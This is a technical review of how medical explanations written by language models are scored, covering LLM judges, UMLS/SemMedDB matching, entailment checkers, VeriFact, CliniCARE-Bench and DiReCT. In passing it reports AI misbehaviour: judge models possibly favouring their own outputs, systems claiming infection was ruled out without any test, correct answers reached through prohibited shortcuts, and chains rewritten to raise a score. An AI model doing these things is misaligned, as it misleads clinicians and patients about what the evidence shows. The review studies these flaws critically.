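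Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *MedMMV* that language-model judges are a reliable substitute for physicians. Their system generates several lines of reasoning about a case, repairs them against the evidence and selects the most reliable. Three language models and 27 physicians rated its answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness and informativeness. The physicians rated 20 samples from each of nine body systems. They agreed well with one another, with intraclass correlations of 0.89 for truthfulness and 0.85 for informativeness, where 1 is perfect agreement. These correlations don't measure agreement between the physicians and the judges.

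The evidence for that agreement is the average gain over ordinary step-by-step answers, on a score out of 100 that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. The gain was 10.32 points in the physicians' ratings and 10.86 in the judges'. The separate ratings agree much less. The physicians' average rating for truthfulness rose from 3.49 to 4.36, while the judges' rose only from 4.17 to 4.26. The physicians' rating for informativeness fell slightly, from 4.17 to 3.94.

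The judges' figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. They rated informativeness at about 4.7, so a rise of 0.09 in truthfulness should add less than 2 points to the combined score. Even if both average gains are right, judges and physicians could disagree about which individual answers improved. Neither rating measures coherence, so close agreement between judges and physicians would provide little evidence about coherence scores.

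### Length, style and knowing the answer

Some judges prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. All three models are now old, but the gap between them suggests that the size of the bias depends heavily on the judge. In NEURON, length can affect the coherence score even when the judge is unbiased, because the program substitutes a score based on the text's length and keywords if it can't find a number in the judge's reply.

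A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. The judge in AI Consilium, GPT-OSS-120B, was one of the eight models under evaluation. It gave its own free-form reports a perfect average of 3.00 for their management plans, while GPT-5.6-Sol, which ranked first overall, averaged 2.77 and the other six models averaged between 1.70 and 2.49. However, GPT-OSS-120B rated its own free-form reports second lowest for safety, and it may simply write thorough plans. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, and physicians' ratings of the same plans would help to show whether it affected the scores.

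Knowing the correct diagnosis could make a judge lenient towards a chain that reaches it. CP-Env's judge sees the correct diagnosis when it rates coherence, although it is instructed not to assume missing steps. GPT-5's low score shows that a good diagnostic record doesn't guarantee a high coherence score, but knowing the diagnosis could still have a smaller effect. A direct test would have the judge rate the same chain twice, with its diagnosis labelled correct once and incorrect once. AI Consilium avoids the problem by withholding the published diagnosis from the judge when it rates coherence.

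### What the parts of LExT measure

LExT, the score that Shailya and colleagues proposed, combines a plausibility score P with a faithfulness score F:

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

This simplifies to 2PF/(P + F), the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower of the two numbers. On questions about pain management, the medical model BioMistral has a P of 0.77 and an F of 0.24. Its LExT score is 0.36, while an ordinary average would be 0.50. The harmonic mean is a sensible way to keep persuasiveness from offsetting low faithfulness, provided that P and F measure what they are named for.

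P is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness relies largely on the similarity between numerical representations of the model's explanation and an expert's. Similarity alone is a weak test, since a blank explanation scored 0.31. Shailya and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a factor based on the share of the explanation's medical terms that also appear in the expert's, raised to the power 0.2. The factor is lenient, since it is still 0.63 when only one term in ten matches. It also does not reflect how the terms are related, so "heart failure causes swelling" and "swelling causes heart failure" receive the same factor.

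Consistency is 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores across repeated answers or rewordings of the question. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so consistency can't fall below 0.75. In one of the paper's examples, similarity drops from 0.87 to 0.32 by the fifth attempt, when the answer has become gibberish. If the first four attempts all scored 0.87, consistency would still be about 0.95. Every model tested scored at least 0.96, which adds almost 0.5 to each plausibility score. Meditron, a medical model that tended to write dialogue instead of answering, reached a plausibility of 0.66 with a correctness of only 0.33. An explanation can also be stable without being faithful to the decision.

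F draws on three tests. In one, a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model judges whether the explanation answers them. This measures whether the explanation is informative on its own terms. In another, the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the score rises if the tested model changes its answer. This measures how readily a supplied explanation sways the model, which could be a sign of suggestibility.

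The remaining test comes closest to measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model's decision. It removes keywords that the model named as important and counts how often the model then answers "Unknown". But a model that often answers "Unknown" even with the keywords present also scores higher. Shailya and colleagues point out that this raised Meditron's score, which was 0.59 for the pain questions.

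The published faithfulness scores also seem to omit the question-answering test. Eleven of the twelve equal the average of the other two tests, apart from rounding. Including the question-answering test would lower Llama 3's faithfulness on the pain questions from 0.58 to 0.46.

### When a coherence check is useful

Coherence still matters, because nobody can check a chain that doesn't state what follows from what. If a model writes "swelling, peptide, old heart attack, so heart failure", a cardiologist can guess at the reasoning but can't say which link is wrong. A coherence check can reject this explanation before anyone checks its details.

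A coherence check can also find contradictions without a medical database or the patient's notes. If the natriuretic peptide is raised in one step and a later step depends on it being normal, at least one of the two steps is false. A program can flag the pair and ask the model to rewrite the chain. Coherence works better as a separate requirement than as part of an average, because under DocCHA's weights a chain with a coherence of only 0.5 still scores 0.8 if its other components are perfect.

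Such a requirement would probably reject few chains from the strongest models, since GPT-5.6-Sol's structured reports averaged 2.97 out of 3 for coherence in AI Consilium. The requirement would be more useful for weaker models.

A chain that passes a coherence check can still be false or leave out what determined the answer. All three variants of the 74-year-old's explanation would pass: the one with the misread symptom, the one with the mistaken kidney rule and the one that leaves out the clinic heading. While developing NEURON, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that a small model had written that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support the heart and circulation, when the patient was receiving neither. That error might not contradict anything else in the narrative.

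## The medical plausibility score and what UMLS can confirm

Detecting a fluent error, such as the mistaken rule about the peptide and the kidneys, requires a source outside the text. DocCHA computes its medical plausibility score, C_med, by searching for a chain's links in UMLS and SemMedDB. How much a match proves depends on what these databases contain and how a program searches them.

### Concepts and codes

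The largest part of UMLS is the Metathesaurus, which merges many medical vocabularies into one database. The May 2026 release has about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, according to the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). They come from 195 sources, including SNOMED CT, billing classifications, lists of drugs and laboratory tests, and the subject headings that librarians use to index medical articles.

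In the Metathesaurus, a concept is a meaning, and each concept has a permanent code. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so they share a code. Editors decide which names belong together, a task that the National Library of Medicine's *UMLS® Reference Manual* (2009) describes as "not an exact science". One name can also have several codes, as with "cold", which may mean a low temperature or the common cold.

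If two source vocabularies give conflicting relations between a pair of concepts, the Metathesaurus includes both. It also includes some relations that look wrong. A match therefore shows only that at least one source contains the link. Each entry is labeled with its source, so developers can leave out unsuitable vocabularies, and the National Library of Medicine says that most applications need such tailoring. For example, non-standard abbreviations can produce false matches when a program reads ordinary text.

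A smaller part of UMLS, the Semantic Network, sorts the concepts into broad categories such as "Disease or Syndrome" and lists the relations that can hold between them (133 categories and 54 relations, according to its manual). These entries describe general possibilities, such as a drug treating a disease. A program that accepted a link on this basis would also accept that paracetamol treats diabetes. To confirm a link in an explanation chain, the program needs a relation between the two specific concepts.

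### Few relations express cause

UMLS stores those specific relations in a table. Each row contains two concepts, a broad code such as "parent" or "synonym", and often a more precise label. The National Library of Medicine's *Abbreviations Used in Data Elements* lists several labels that suit a diagnostic explanation, including "cause of", "due to" and "disease may have finding". But 672,532 of the relations that the National Library of Medicine itself has added have the broad code "other" and no label, so a match with one of these confirms that two concepts are related but not how.

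The National Library of Medicine also publishes counts for each vocabulary. In SNOMED CT, relations that classify or locate a disease far outnumber those that explain it:

| Relation | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Is a | Viral pneumonia is a pneumonia | 1,155,987 |
| Finding site | Pneumonia is in the lung | 394,751 |
| Associated morphology | A heart attack involves dead tissue | 296,833 |
| Same as | An old entry means the same as its replacement | 111,294 |
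| Causative agent | A parasite causes malaria | 90,935 |
| Due to | A type of anaemia is due to kidney disease | 25,440 |
| Definitional manifestation | A seizure disorder involves seizures | 10,929 |

The last three relations add up to about 127,000 pairs, roughly 3% of the total for SNOMED CT. "Is a" is nine times as common as all three combined. Even 3% overstates how much SNOMED CT can help, because causative agents are mostly organisms and substances. Relations with these agents can confirm that a parasite causes malaria, but not that weakened heart muscle leads to fluid retention. "Due to", which would suit that kind of step, accounts for less than 1% of the relations.

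SNOMED CT's definitional relationships cover what is always true of a disorder, so they don't link heart failure to swollen legs, which many patients never have. Swelling is still useful evidence of heart failure, and much of diagnosis depends on findings like this that are common in a disease but not part of its definition.

The NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary within UMLS, comes closer to what is needed to check a diagnostic chain. It has separate labels for findings that a disease has, may have and excludes, and a program could use the "excludes" label to refute a link. But most of its entries serve other purposes. According to the National Library of Medicine, it has 359,686 entries that assign concepts to subsets and 206,266 "is a" relations, and each of these groups is larger than the number of links from diseases to findings.

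### Statements extracted from abstracts

SNOMED CT has so few causal relations that many of the matches for an ordinary diagnostic chain would have to come from SemMedDB, a database of statements that a program called SemRep extracted from PubMed records. It contains 130,480,195 statements from about 37.2 million records, according to the National Library of Medicine's *SemMedDB Database Download*.

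SemRep divides a sentence into phrases, and another program, MetaMap, matches the phrases with UMLS concepts (Kilicoglu, Rosemblat and colleagues, 2020, *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep*). SemRep then uses 1,366 rules to look for words that signal a relation, such as the verb "result" followed by "from", which signals a cause. Finally, it checks that the relation is allowed between the concepts' categories and looks for a negation.

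One of the paper's examples is a sentence about kidney infections (pyelonephritis) in cattle, which most often result from urinary infections that spread upwards. SemRep extracts "urinary tract infection causes pyelonephritis" and records the connection with cattle as a separate statement. The causal statement happens to hold for people too, but a program that looked up only that statement wouldn't retrieve the information that the evidence came from cattle.

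To measure SemRep's accuracy, Kilicoglu and colleagues compared its output with 1,371 relations that people had marked in 500 sentences. They report precision (the share of extracted relations that were correct) and recall (the share of marked relations that SemRep found).

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the marked relations | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Allowing for interchangeable concepts and marking errors | 0.69 | 0.42 |
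| Chemicals that cause diseases, a separate set of 500 abstracts | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Kilicoglu and colleagues consider the second row the fairer measure. It shows that about three in ten extracted relations were wrong and that SemRep missed more than half of the relations it should have found. If that error rate held across all of SemMedDB, the database would contain some 40 million false statements. The high precision for chemicals suggests that a match for "amlodipine causes swelling" deserves more trust than a typical match.

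SemMedDB is also out of date. Its final update covers PubMed up to 8 May 2024, and the library stopped maintaining the tools at the end of that year. By default, SemRep uses the 2006 edition of UMLS because later editions contain more ambiguous names. A disease named since then may therefore have no code. The NCATS Translator's *SemMedDB Minimal Reference Ingest Guide (RIG)*, from a US project that combines biomedical databases, describes a processed subset of SemMedDB as suitable for generating hypotheses. Researchers can test a hypothesis before anyone relies on it, but C_med counts a match as support for a diagnosis without such a test.

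### One link through the matching procedure

The definition of C_med names no program for finding concepts and no rule for what counts as a match. Any implementation has to settle both. Suppose the explanation for the 74-year-old includes the link "earlier MI → heart failure". A program could check it in five stages:

1. Find the medical terms in the text, "MI" and "heart failure".
2. Choose a UMLS code for each, here the codes for myocardial infarction and heart failure.
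3. Decide which relation the arrow expresses, here that one causes the other.
4. Look for that relation in the databases or, if there is none, for a path through other concepts.
5. Return a verdict.

An error at the first stage can make an absent symptom count as support for a diagnosis. DocCHA's graph for the feverish toddler includes "no cough". If the program picks out "cough" and drops the "no", it will search for a relation between cough and viral respiratory infection. It will probably find one, and C_med will rise because of a symptom the boy doesn't have. SemRep looks for negation using a list of 354 phrases, but it applies each one only within a window of two concepts, so it might treat the last symptoms in "no runny nose, sore throat, cough or diarrhoea" as present.

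Choosing the wrong code can be just as hard to notice. "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. A leaking valve can cause heart failure too, so the program could confirm the link for a disease the woman has never had. Similarly, a program that matched only the word "cold" in the description of the toddler's cold hands might choose the common cold and find good support for a viral respiratory infection. Kilicoglu and colleagues had to block many such errors by hand, including one that matched "favor" with a brand of food supplement.

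It is easy to confuse cause and effect when reading the UMLS relation table. WorldVistA's *RXNORM RELATED CONCEPTS (129.22) FILE* documents a table of drug relations that follows the same general format. In that table, the label describes how the second concept relates to the first. If myocardial infarction comes first, heart failure second and the label is "due to", the row means that heart failure is due to myocardial infarction. A program that reads the row from left to right will wrongly conclude that myocardial infarction is due to heart failure.

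A program that ignores the labels finds a match whichever way the arrow points, because the table has one row for each direction of such a relation. It would treat "swollen legs cause heart failure" and "heart failure causes swollen legs" as equally sound. It might also accept the mistaken kidney rule, because natriuretic peptide does affect how the kidneys handle salt, though in the opposite way.

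Concepts that are too general produce matches that are true but are weak evidence for the claimed link. If the program finds no code for "weakened heart muscle", it might use "heart disease" instead. It could then confirm the link from the heart attack because a heart attack is a heart disease, without checking whether the attack had weakened the muscle. SemMedDB includes a table of 259 generic concepts that a developer can use to filter out some of these matches.

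Searching for paths adds many more false matches. Swelling of the leg and a broken leg both have the leg as their site, so a two-step path joins them even though they may be unrelated. A concept with many neighbours, known as a hub, creates many such paths. If 1,000 disorders share a site, that site joins 499,500 pairs of them.

One remedy is to restrict which relations a path can use. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves UMLS paths for a model's prompt. A physician on the team kept 107 of the 270 relation types, including "causative agent of", and left out the inverse of "is a". The researchers also gave less weight to concepts such as "recent", which rarely led to a useful diagnosis. A program that checks explanations should also require every arrow on a path to point the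 same way. Otherwise, it could repeat the mistake of inferring heart failure from standing all day.

At the last stage, C_med marks each link only as found or not found. A link may be missing because it is false, because no source includes it, or because the program chose the wrong code. Reporting these cases separately would give a doctor more information than the score does. The program could also show the source of each match. SemMedDB stores the sentences from the abstracts, so a reader could see that a statement about kidney infection came from a study of cattle.

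### How often programs choose the right code

The accuracy of entity linkers, the programs that match text with ontology codes, limits every later step. MetaMap's F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 on several benchmarks that Kilicoglu and colleagues cite. Concept matching was also the largest single source of SemRep's errors, at 26.9%. Mistakes about which concepts a relation connects accounted for another 14%.

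Finding a symptom in the text seems to be easier than matching it to the right medical term. *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine* (Marro, Collias and colleagues, 2023) uses a language-processing system that finds symptoms in written cases with an F1 score of 0.86, then matches each one to a term in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a list of the abnormalities that occur in human diseases. The right term was among the system's top five suggestions only 53% of the time.

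The top suggestion can't be right more often than that. If a link joins two symptoms and the errors are independent, the system would choose both codes correctly at most 28% of the time. Links from a symptom to a disease should be coded correctly more often, because writers usually give diseases their standard names. Patients' own words are harder to code, because a linker has to work out that "shortness of breath" means dyspnoea and that "water tablets" are diuretics.

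Language also affects coverage. In the Metathesaurus, 61.2% of names are English and 0.53% are Chinese, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Statistics* (2025). Liu and colleagues translated consultations with Google Translate, which makes far more names available but adds another step at which the wording can change.

Today's language models may well be better at using context, such as recognizing that "MI" in a note about blocked arteries means a heart attack. Asking a model to write the UMLS code directly is still risky, because the codes are arbitrary. The code for heart failure doesn't resemble the codes for other heart diseases, so a model has to recall it exactly, and one wrong digit may give the code of an unrelated concept. It would be safer to search the Metathesaurus for possible names, let the model choose among them and have the program fill in the code.

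### What the share of matched links misses

Even a perfect linker would leave C_med easy to raise without improving the explanation. Suppose a chain has four links and the databases contain two of them:

| Change to the chain | Matched links | C_med |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Add four trivial links | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Delete the two unmatched links | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Add a correct step that no database contains | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

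The trivial links could be "heart attack → heart disease", "heart failure → heart disease", "breathlessness → respiratory symptom" and "swollen leg → leg symptom". All four are true, but none helps explain why this woman has heart failure. With DocCHA's weight of 0.3 on C_med, they add 0.075 to the total score. A developer could prevent this by counting only causes and manifestations on a path from a finding to the diagnosis.

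Deleting links is harder to prevent. The steps most likely to be missing from the databases are those that describe the patient in detail, such as her stopping her water tablets because they kept her up at night. Leaving out these steps raises C_med but makes the explanation less informative. A system that rewrites its chains until they score well may gradually remove the details a doctor most needs.

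Explanations that rely on new discoveries also score lower. If a medicine approved in 2025 turns out to cause swollen legs, SemMedDB can't contain reports from patients treated after approval, because it only covers abstracts up to May 2024. UMLS grew from about 3.45 million concepts in the first release of 2025 to 3.53 million a year later, but adding a concept for a new medicine doesn't add a relation between that medicine and its side effects.

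A link's absence from the databases is only weak evidence that it is false. Suppose 80% of a model's links are true, and the databases contain 60% of the true links and, through errors, 10% of the false ones. A match then raises the probability that a link is true from 80% to 96%, while the lack of a match lowers it to 64%.

The evidence is weaker still for rare mechanisms. Suppose SemRep has a 42% chance of extracting a relation from any sentence that states it, independently of the other sentences. A relation stated in five sentences then has a 93% chance of being in SemMedDB, compared with 42% for a relation stated in only one. C_med is therefore biased towards explanations that researchers have written about often. SemRep also has more opportunities to extract a false relation between concepts that are often discussed together.

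A match also can't show that a general fact applies to the patient. UMLS has no information about this woman, so even complete coverage would not show that the model had misread her notes about night-time breathlessness.

### What finding frequencies add

A match in UMLS does not show how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis. In the earlier comparison of heart failure with asthma, swollen legs occurred in 70% and 10% of patients respectively, a likelihood ratio of 7 in favour of heart failure. Breathlessness occurred in 90% of each group, a ratio of 1, but C_med scores both findings' links to heart failure equally.

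The Human Phenotype Ontology can help because it records how often many findings occur in particular diseases. It has more than 13,000 terms, arranged from general to specific abnormalities. Marro and colleagues use these frequencies to grade the reasons in an explanation when the correct diagnosis is already known. They developed the method on 206 cases from Spanish medical examinations, with doctors' explanations of why one answer was right and the others wrong.

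A symptom gains a point if it belongs to the correct disease and another if it occurs in more than 70% of patients with that disease. It gains two more points if it belongs only to the correct disease and occurs in fewer than 30% of patients. It loses a point if it also belongs to one of the wrong diagnoses. For example, a symptom that occurs in 20% of patients with the correct disease and in none of the wrong diagnoses scores 3, while one that occurs in 90% of patients with each candidate disease scores 1.

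The method can also use missing symptoms. If a symptom is common in a wrong diagnosis and the patient doesn't have it, its absence gains a point as a reason to reject that diagnosis. For the toddler, not having a cough could count against a respiratory infection if more than 70% of children with the infection have a cough.

But the point system discards much of the information in the frequencies. With the figures for heart failure and asthma, breathlessness scores 1 when heart failure is the correct diagnosis, because it gains two points for being common in heart failure and loses one for also occurring in asthma. Swollen legs score 0, because 70% isn't above the threshold and they lose a point for occurring in 10% of asthma patients. Breathlessness therefore scores higher, although it is less informative. Using the likelihood ratio directly would avoid this, but it would require a reliable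 frequency of the symptom in each disease.

The Human Phenotype Ontology has no such figures for many common illnesses, because it mainly covers rare and hereditary diseases. It includes heart failure mostly as an abnormality that occurs in other diseases. A program could use it to find inherited disorders that lead to heart failure, but would need another source for how often heart failure causes leg swelling.

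## Checking each step against the patient's record and the literature

Checking an explanation begins with splitting it into statements that are true or false on their own. Statements about the patient have to match her record, while general medical claims need support from research or guidelines. For example, UMLS may support the claim that a heart attack can lead to heart failure, but only the 74-year-old's notes can show whether she has had a heart attack.

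### Splitting a chain into claims

The third link of her chain, "earlier heart attack → weakened heart muscle", contains three claims:

- She has had a heart attack.
- Her heart muscle is weak.
- The heart attack weakened it.

A checker can look for the first two claims in the patient's notes. The third is a causal claim, which can be false even when the first two are true.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, also called VeriFact, that checks text about patients against their hospital notes. In one real case, a language model had written that a 77-year-old man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but according to the nursing notes, doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure. VeriFact caught the error because it kept the reason as part of the claim. A program that checked only the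 two facts separately would have found both true and missed the error.

Splitting a summary into claims can also introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, followed by several conditions for which the tests had found no evidence. The model that split it produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

The score also depends on how many claims an explanation is split into. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts. Some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others. Suppose an explanation contains one false claim. If a model splits the explanation into 5 claims, 80% of them are true, but if another model splits it into 13, 92% are true.

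### What entailment classifiers learn

An entailment classifier takes a premise, such as a sentence from the notes, and a hypothesis, such as a claim from the explanation. It predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI, a widely used data set for this task. Four clinicians read sentences from patients' medical histories. For each one, they wrote a sentence that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the patient had type 2 diabetes, for example, she definitely had a chronic condition and might have high blood pressure. The clinicians produced 14,049 pairs of sentences.

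In a pilot study, a second clinician labelled pairs written by the first. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, which corresponds to giving the same label to about 85% of pairs. Most disagreements were about whether a statement was definitely or only possibly true.

Recent general-purpose models score at about that level. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5 labelled 86.3% of the English pairs correctly and GPT-5-mini 88.6%. Scores also depend on the test conditions and the language. Gemma-3-27B scored 82.6% in that paper and 88.7% in *HealMed* (2026), where its score fell to 57.3% in Zulu.

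A classifier can do fairly well on MedNLI without reading the notes. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it chose the right label 62.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This was possible because the clinicians who wrote the hypotheses had predictable habits. They often wrote false statements by negating the premise or saying that the patient was healthy, and 83.8% of the pairs that fit this pattern were contradictions. For statements that might be true, they often supplied a plausible cause of the patient's condition, and 57.8% of those pairs were neutral. A classifier that learned these habits might reject "no cough" because of the "no", even if the notes confirm it.

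Using entailment to check diagnostic links has a more basic problem that better training data would not solve. If a premise entails a conclusion, the conclusion must be true whenever the premise is. Swollen legs suggest heart failure but don't entail it. One MedNLI example pairs an X-ray showing mild heart failure with the claim that the patient complains of a cough, and the correct label is "neutral". An accurate classifier should therefore label most links in a sound diagnostic chain neutral. This is a problem for DocCHA, which gives entailment a weight of 0.3 in its score. Entailment is a good test of whether the notes support a claim about the patient, but a likelihood ratio better expresses how strongly a finding supports a diagnosis.

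### Checking claims against the whole record

The premises in MedNLI average 20 tokens, but a hospital record can contain hundreds of notes. VeriFact therefore splits the record into facts as well. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts and asks a language model for a verdict. "Supported" means the facts back the whole claim, "not supported" covers contradictions and partly correct claims, and "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter.

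Here is how three claims about the 74-year-old might fare, with contradiction as a separate verdict:

| Claim in the explanation | Closest passage in her notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She had a heart attack four years ago | "Heart attack four years ago, stent fitted" | Supported |
| She wakes breathless at night | "Sleeps flat, no breathlessness at night" | Contradicted |
| Her heart muscle is weak | None, and no heart scan on file | Not mentioned |

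The model should remove the contradicted claim and reconsider the diagnosis without it. The unmentioned claim may be invented, or it may be a reasonable inference that an ultrasound of the heart could confirm. Quoting the exact passage makes the verdicts much easier to review, because a program can search the record to confirm that the passage exists, and a doctor can then read one line to decide whether it supports the claim.

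Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and the majority label usually counted as correct. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's best results matched the correct label for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

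Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. But their comparison favours VeriFact, because they measured its agreement with the majority of clinicians and each clinician's agreement with another individual, and it is easier to agree with a majority. If the clinicians' disagreements were usually two against one, the average clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of single claims. These estimates slightly favour the clinicians, since each one's own vote counts towards the majority. By these estimates, VeriFact was about as good as a clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single claims.

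High overall agreement is also weak evidence that a program finds errors well. VeriFact judged 27 of the 30 claims in the septic shock summary to be supported. If those verdicts are right, a program that always answered "supported" would be correct for 90% of the claims and find none of the errors. Clinicians also find errors hard to identify. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time on statements in model-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported". Pairs would agree about that often if the three clinicians split two against one on every such statement.

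VeriFact also treats the record as true. Doctors sometimes copy old mistakes into new notes, and a later correction doesn't remove them from earlier notes. If a note wrongly lists a heart attack, VeriFact may confirm a claim that the patient had one.

### Why omissions escape

If the model deletes the two failed claims about the 74-year-old, every remaining claim in the table passes, even if the explanation omits her amlodipine. A claim-by-claim checker tests only what the explanation states, so it does not detect a missing medicine. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact does not address omissions.

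Munnangi and colleagues measure accuracy and completeness separately. Let d be the notes, S the set of sentences in them and C the set of claims. The expression [d ⊨ c] equals 1 if the notes entail claim c, and 0 otherwise.

fact precision = (1/|C|) Σ [d ⊨ c]

fact recall = (1/|S|) Σ [C ⊨ s]

Precision is the share of claims that the notes support, and recall is the share of sentences in the notes that the claims cover. This version of recall suits FactEHR, where the facts are supposed to reproduce a whole note, but not a diagnostic explanation, which should leave out most of the record. If the woman's notes contain 200 sentences and a good explanation covers the 8 that matter, its recall is 4%. A useful measure of completeness requires a list of the findings that matter.

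*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 25 types of question about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each type comes with 30 real patients and a list of four to eleven required findings, which clinicians helped to write. Sixteen AI systems searched the records and wrote reports with citations. The cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of their claims, but the reports covered only 60% to 84% of the required findings.

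| System | Claims that the cited evidence supports | Required findings in the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.1% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 60.4% |

Opus 5 produced the most complete reports but had the second-lowest share of supported claims. Across the systems, the cited evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted most of the unsupported claims. Contradictions were three to five times rarer. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and the five systems with the highest share of supported claims all use OpenAI models. Chatrath and colleagues attribute such differences to the software that runs each model, but they could also arise partly because the judge scores reports like its own more favorably.

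Systems also treated missing tests as negative results. One patient had cirrhosis, confusion caused by liver failure, and fluid in the abdomen. The record contained no test of the fluid, so it could not show whether the fluid was infected. Thirteen of the sixteen systems still gave a definite answer, and seven of those stated that infection had been ruled out. The other three correctly answered that data were missing, but their reports met none of the criteria for a sound investigation.

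The clinicians had listed shortcuts of this kind as prohibited. When Chatrath and colleagues stopped giving credit for correct answers that relied on one, the systems' accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. For the worst affected system, about one in five correct answers had involved a prohibited shortcut.

### DiReCT and the physicians' path

DiReCT, the set of 511 hospital notes that Wang and colleagues assembled, also records which step of the diagnosis each finding supports. Nine physicians marked an average of 8.5 observations per note. They wrote a rationale for each observation and assigned the observation to a diagnosis on a path from a broad suspicion to the final diagnosis, such as from "suspected stroke" to "haemorrhagic stroke". Three senior experts checked the annotations.

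A model has to reproduce this path from a note that doesn't state the diagnosis. If O is the set of observations that the physicians marked and Ô is the model's set, then:

completeness = |O ∩ Ô| / |O ∪ Ô|

This penalises both missing and superfluous observations. Two further scores use the number of shared observations for which the model also gives a matching rationale and assigns the same diagnosis. One divides that number by the number of shared observations, and the other by the number of all observations in either set.

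Suppose the physicians and the model each list eight observations and have five in common. Together they list eleven different observations, so completeness is 5/11, or 0.45. If the rationale and diagnosis match for three of the five, the explanation scores are 3/5 (0.60) for the shared observations and 3/11 (0.27) for all eleven.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported these results for models that had access to a knowledge graph of diagnostic guidelines:

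| Measure | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 61.1% | 65.2% |
| Completeness of observations | 0.371 | 0.258 |
| Matching explanations, among shared observations | 0.645 | 0.549 |
| Matching explanations, among all observations | 0.273 | 0.152 |

Llama 3 reached the correct diagnosis more often than GPT-4 Turbo, but its explanations matched the physicians' much less closely. This is another reason not to judge explanations by diagnostic accuracy. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

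One of GPT-4's errors would have passed a claim-by-claim check, because the findings it cited were true but it attached them to the wrong steps. A patient with a haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) had a pool of blood in the thalamus and had also temporarily lost vision. GPT-4 found both facts in the note, but it treated the loss of vision as proof of an ischaemic stroke, which a blocked artery causes, and gave the blood little importance. According to the physicians, the loss of vision supported only a suspicion of stroke, while the blood was the key evidence for the final diagnosis.

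A low DiReCT score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because another competent doctor might cite different findings. The matching is also imperfect. Llama 3 8B did it and agreed with physicians about 89% of the time on observations and 84% on rationales.

Some of the notes are also easier to diagnose than the originals. In 73 cases, the note lacked a finding that the final diagnosis required, so the annotators added a plausible one. GPT-4 Turbo diagnosed 58.9% of the altered notes correctly, compared with 26.0% of the originals. In a real clinic, a good explanation of such a case would identify the missing finding and might not give a final diagnosis.

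### Explanations of electrocardiograms

A patient's record may include images, which a program like VeriFact can't check if it reads only notes. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025) gave 928 images of electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to judge whether each patient was having a heart attack and explain which parts of the trace were abnormal. An emergency physician and a cardiologist then reviewed a sample of the explanations.

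| Rating | GPT-4o, 40 explanations | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 2 (5%) | 12 (32.4%) |
| Partly correct | 15 (37.5%) | 5 (13.5%) |
| Completely incorrect | 23 (57.5%) | 20 (54.1%) |

Lee and colleagues sampled similar numbers of right and wrong diagnoses, so these percentages don't show how often each model's explanations are correct overall. Gemini called almost every trace a heart attack. False alarms made up about 70% of its answers but only 27% of the sample, so its overall rate of correct explanations may well have been lower than 32.4%.

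The sample shows that a correct diagnosis can come with a flawed explanation. GPT-4o diagnosed 20 of the 40 cases correctly but gave only two fully correct explanations, so at least 18 of its 20 correct diagnoses had flawed explanations. For Gemini, at least 8 of 20 correct diagnoses did.

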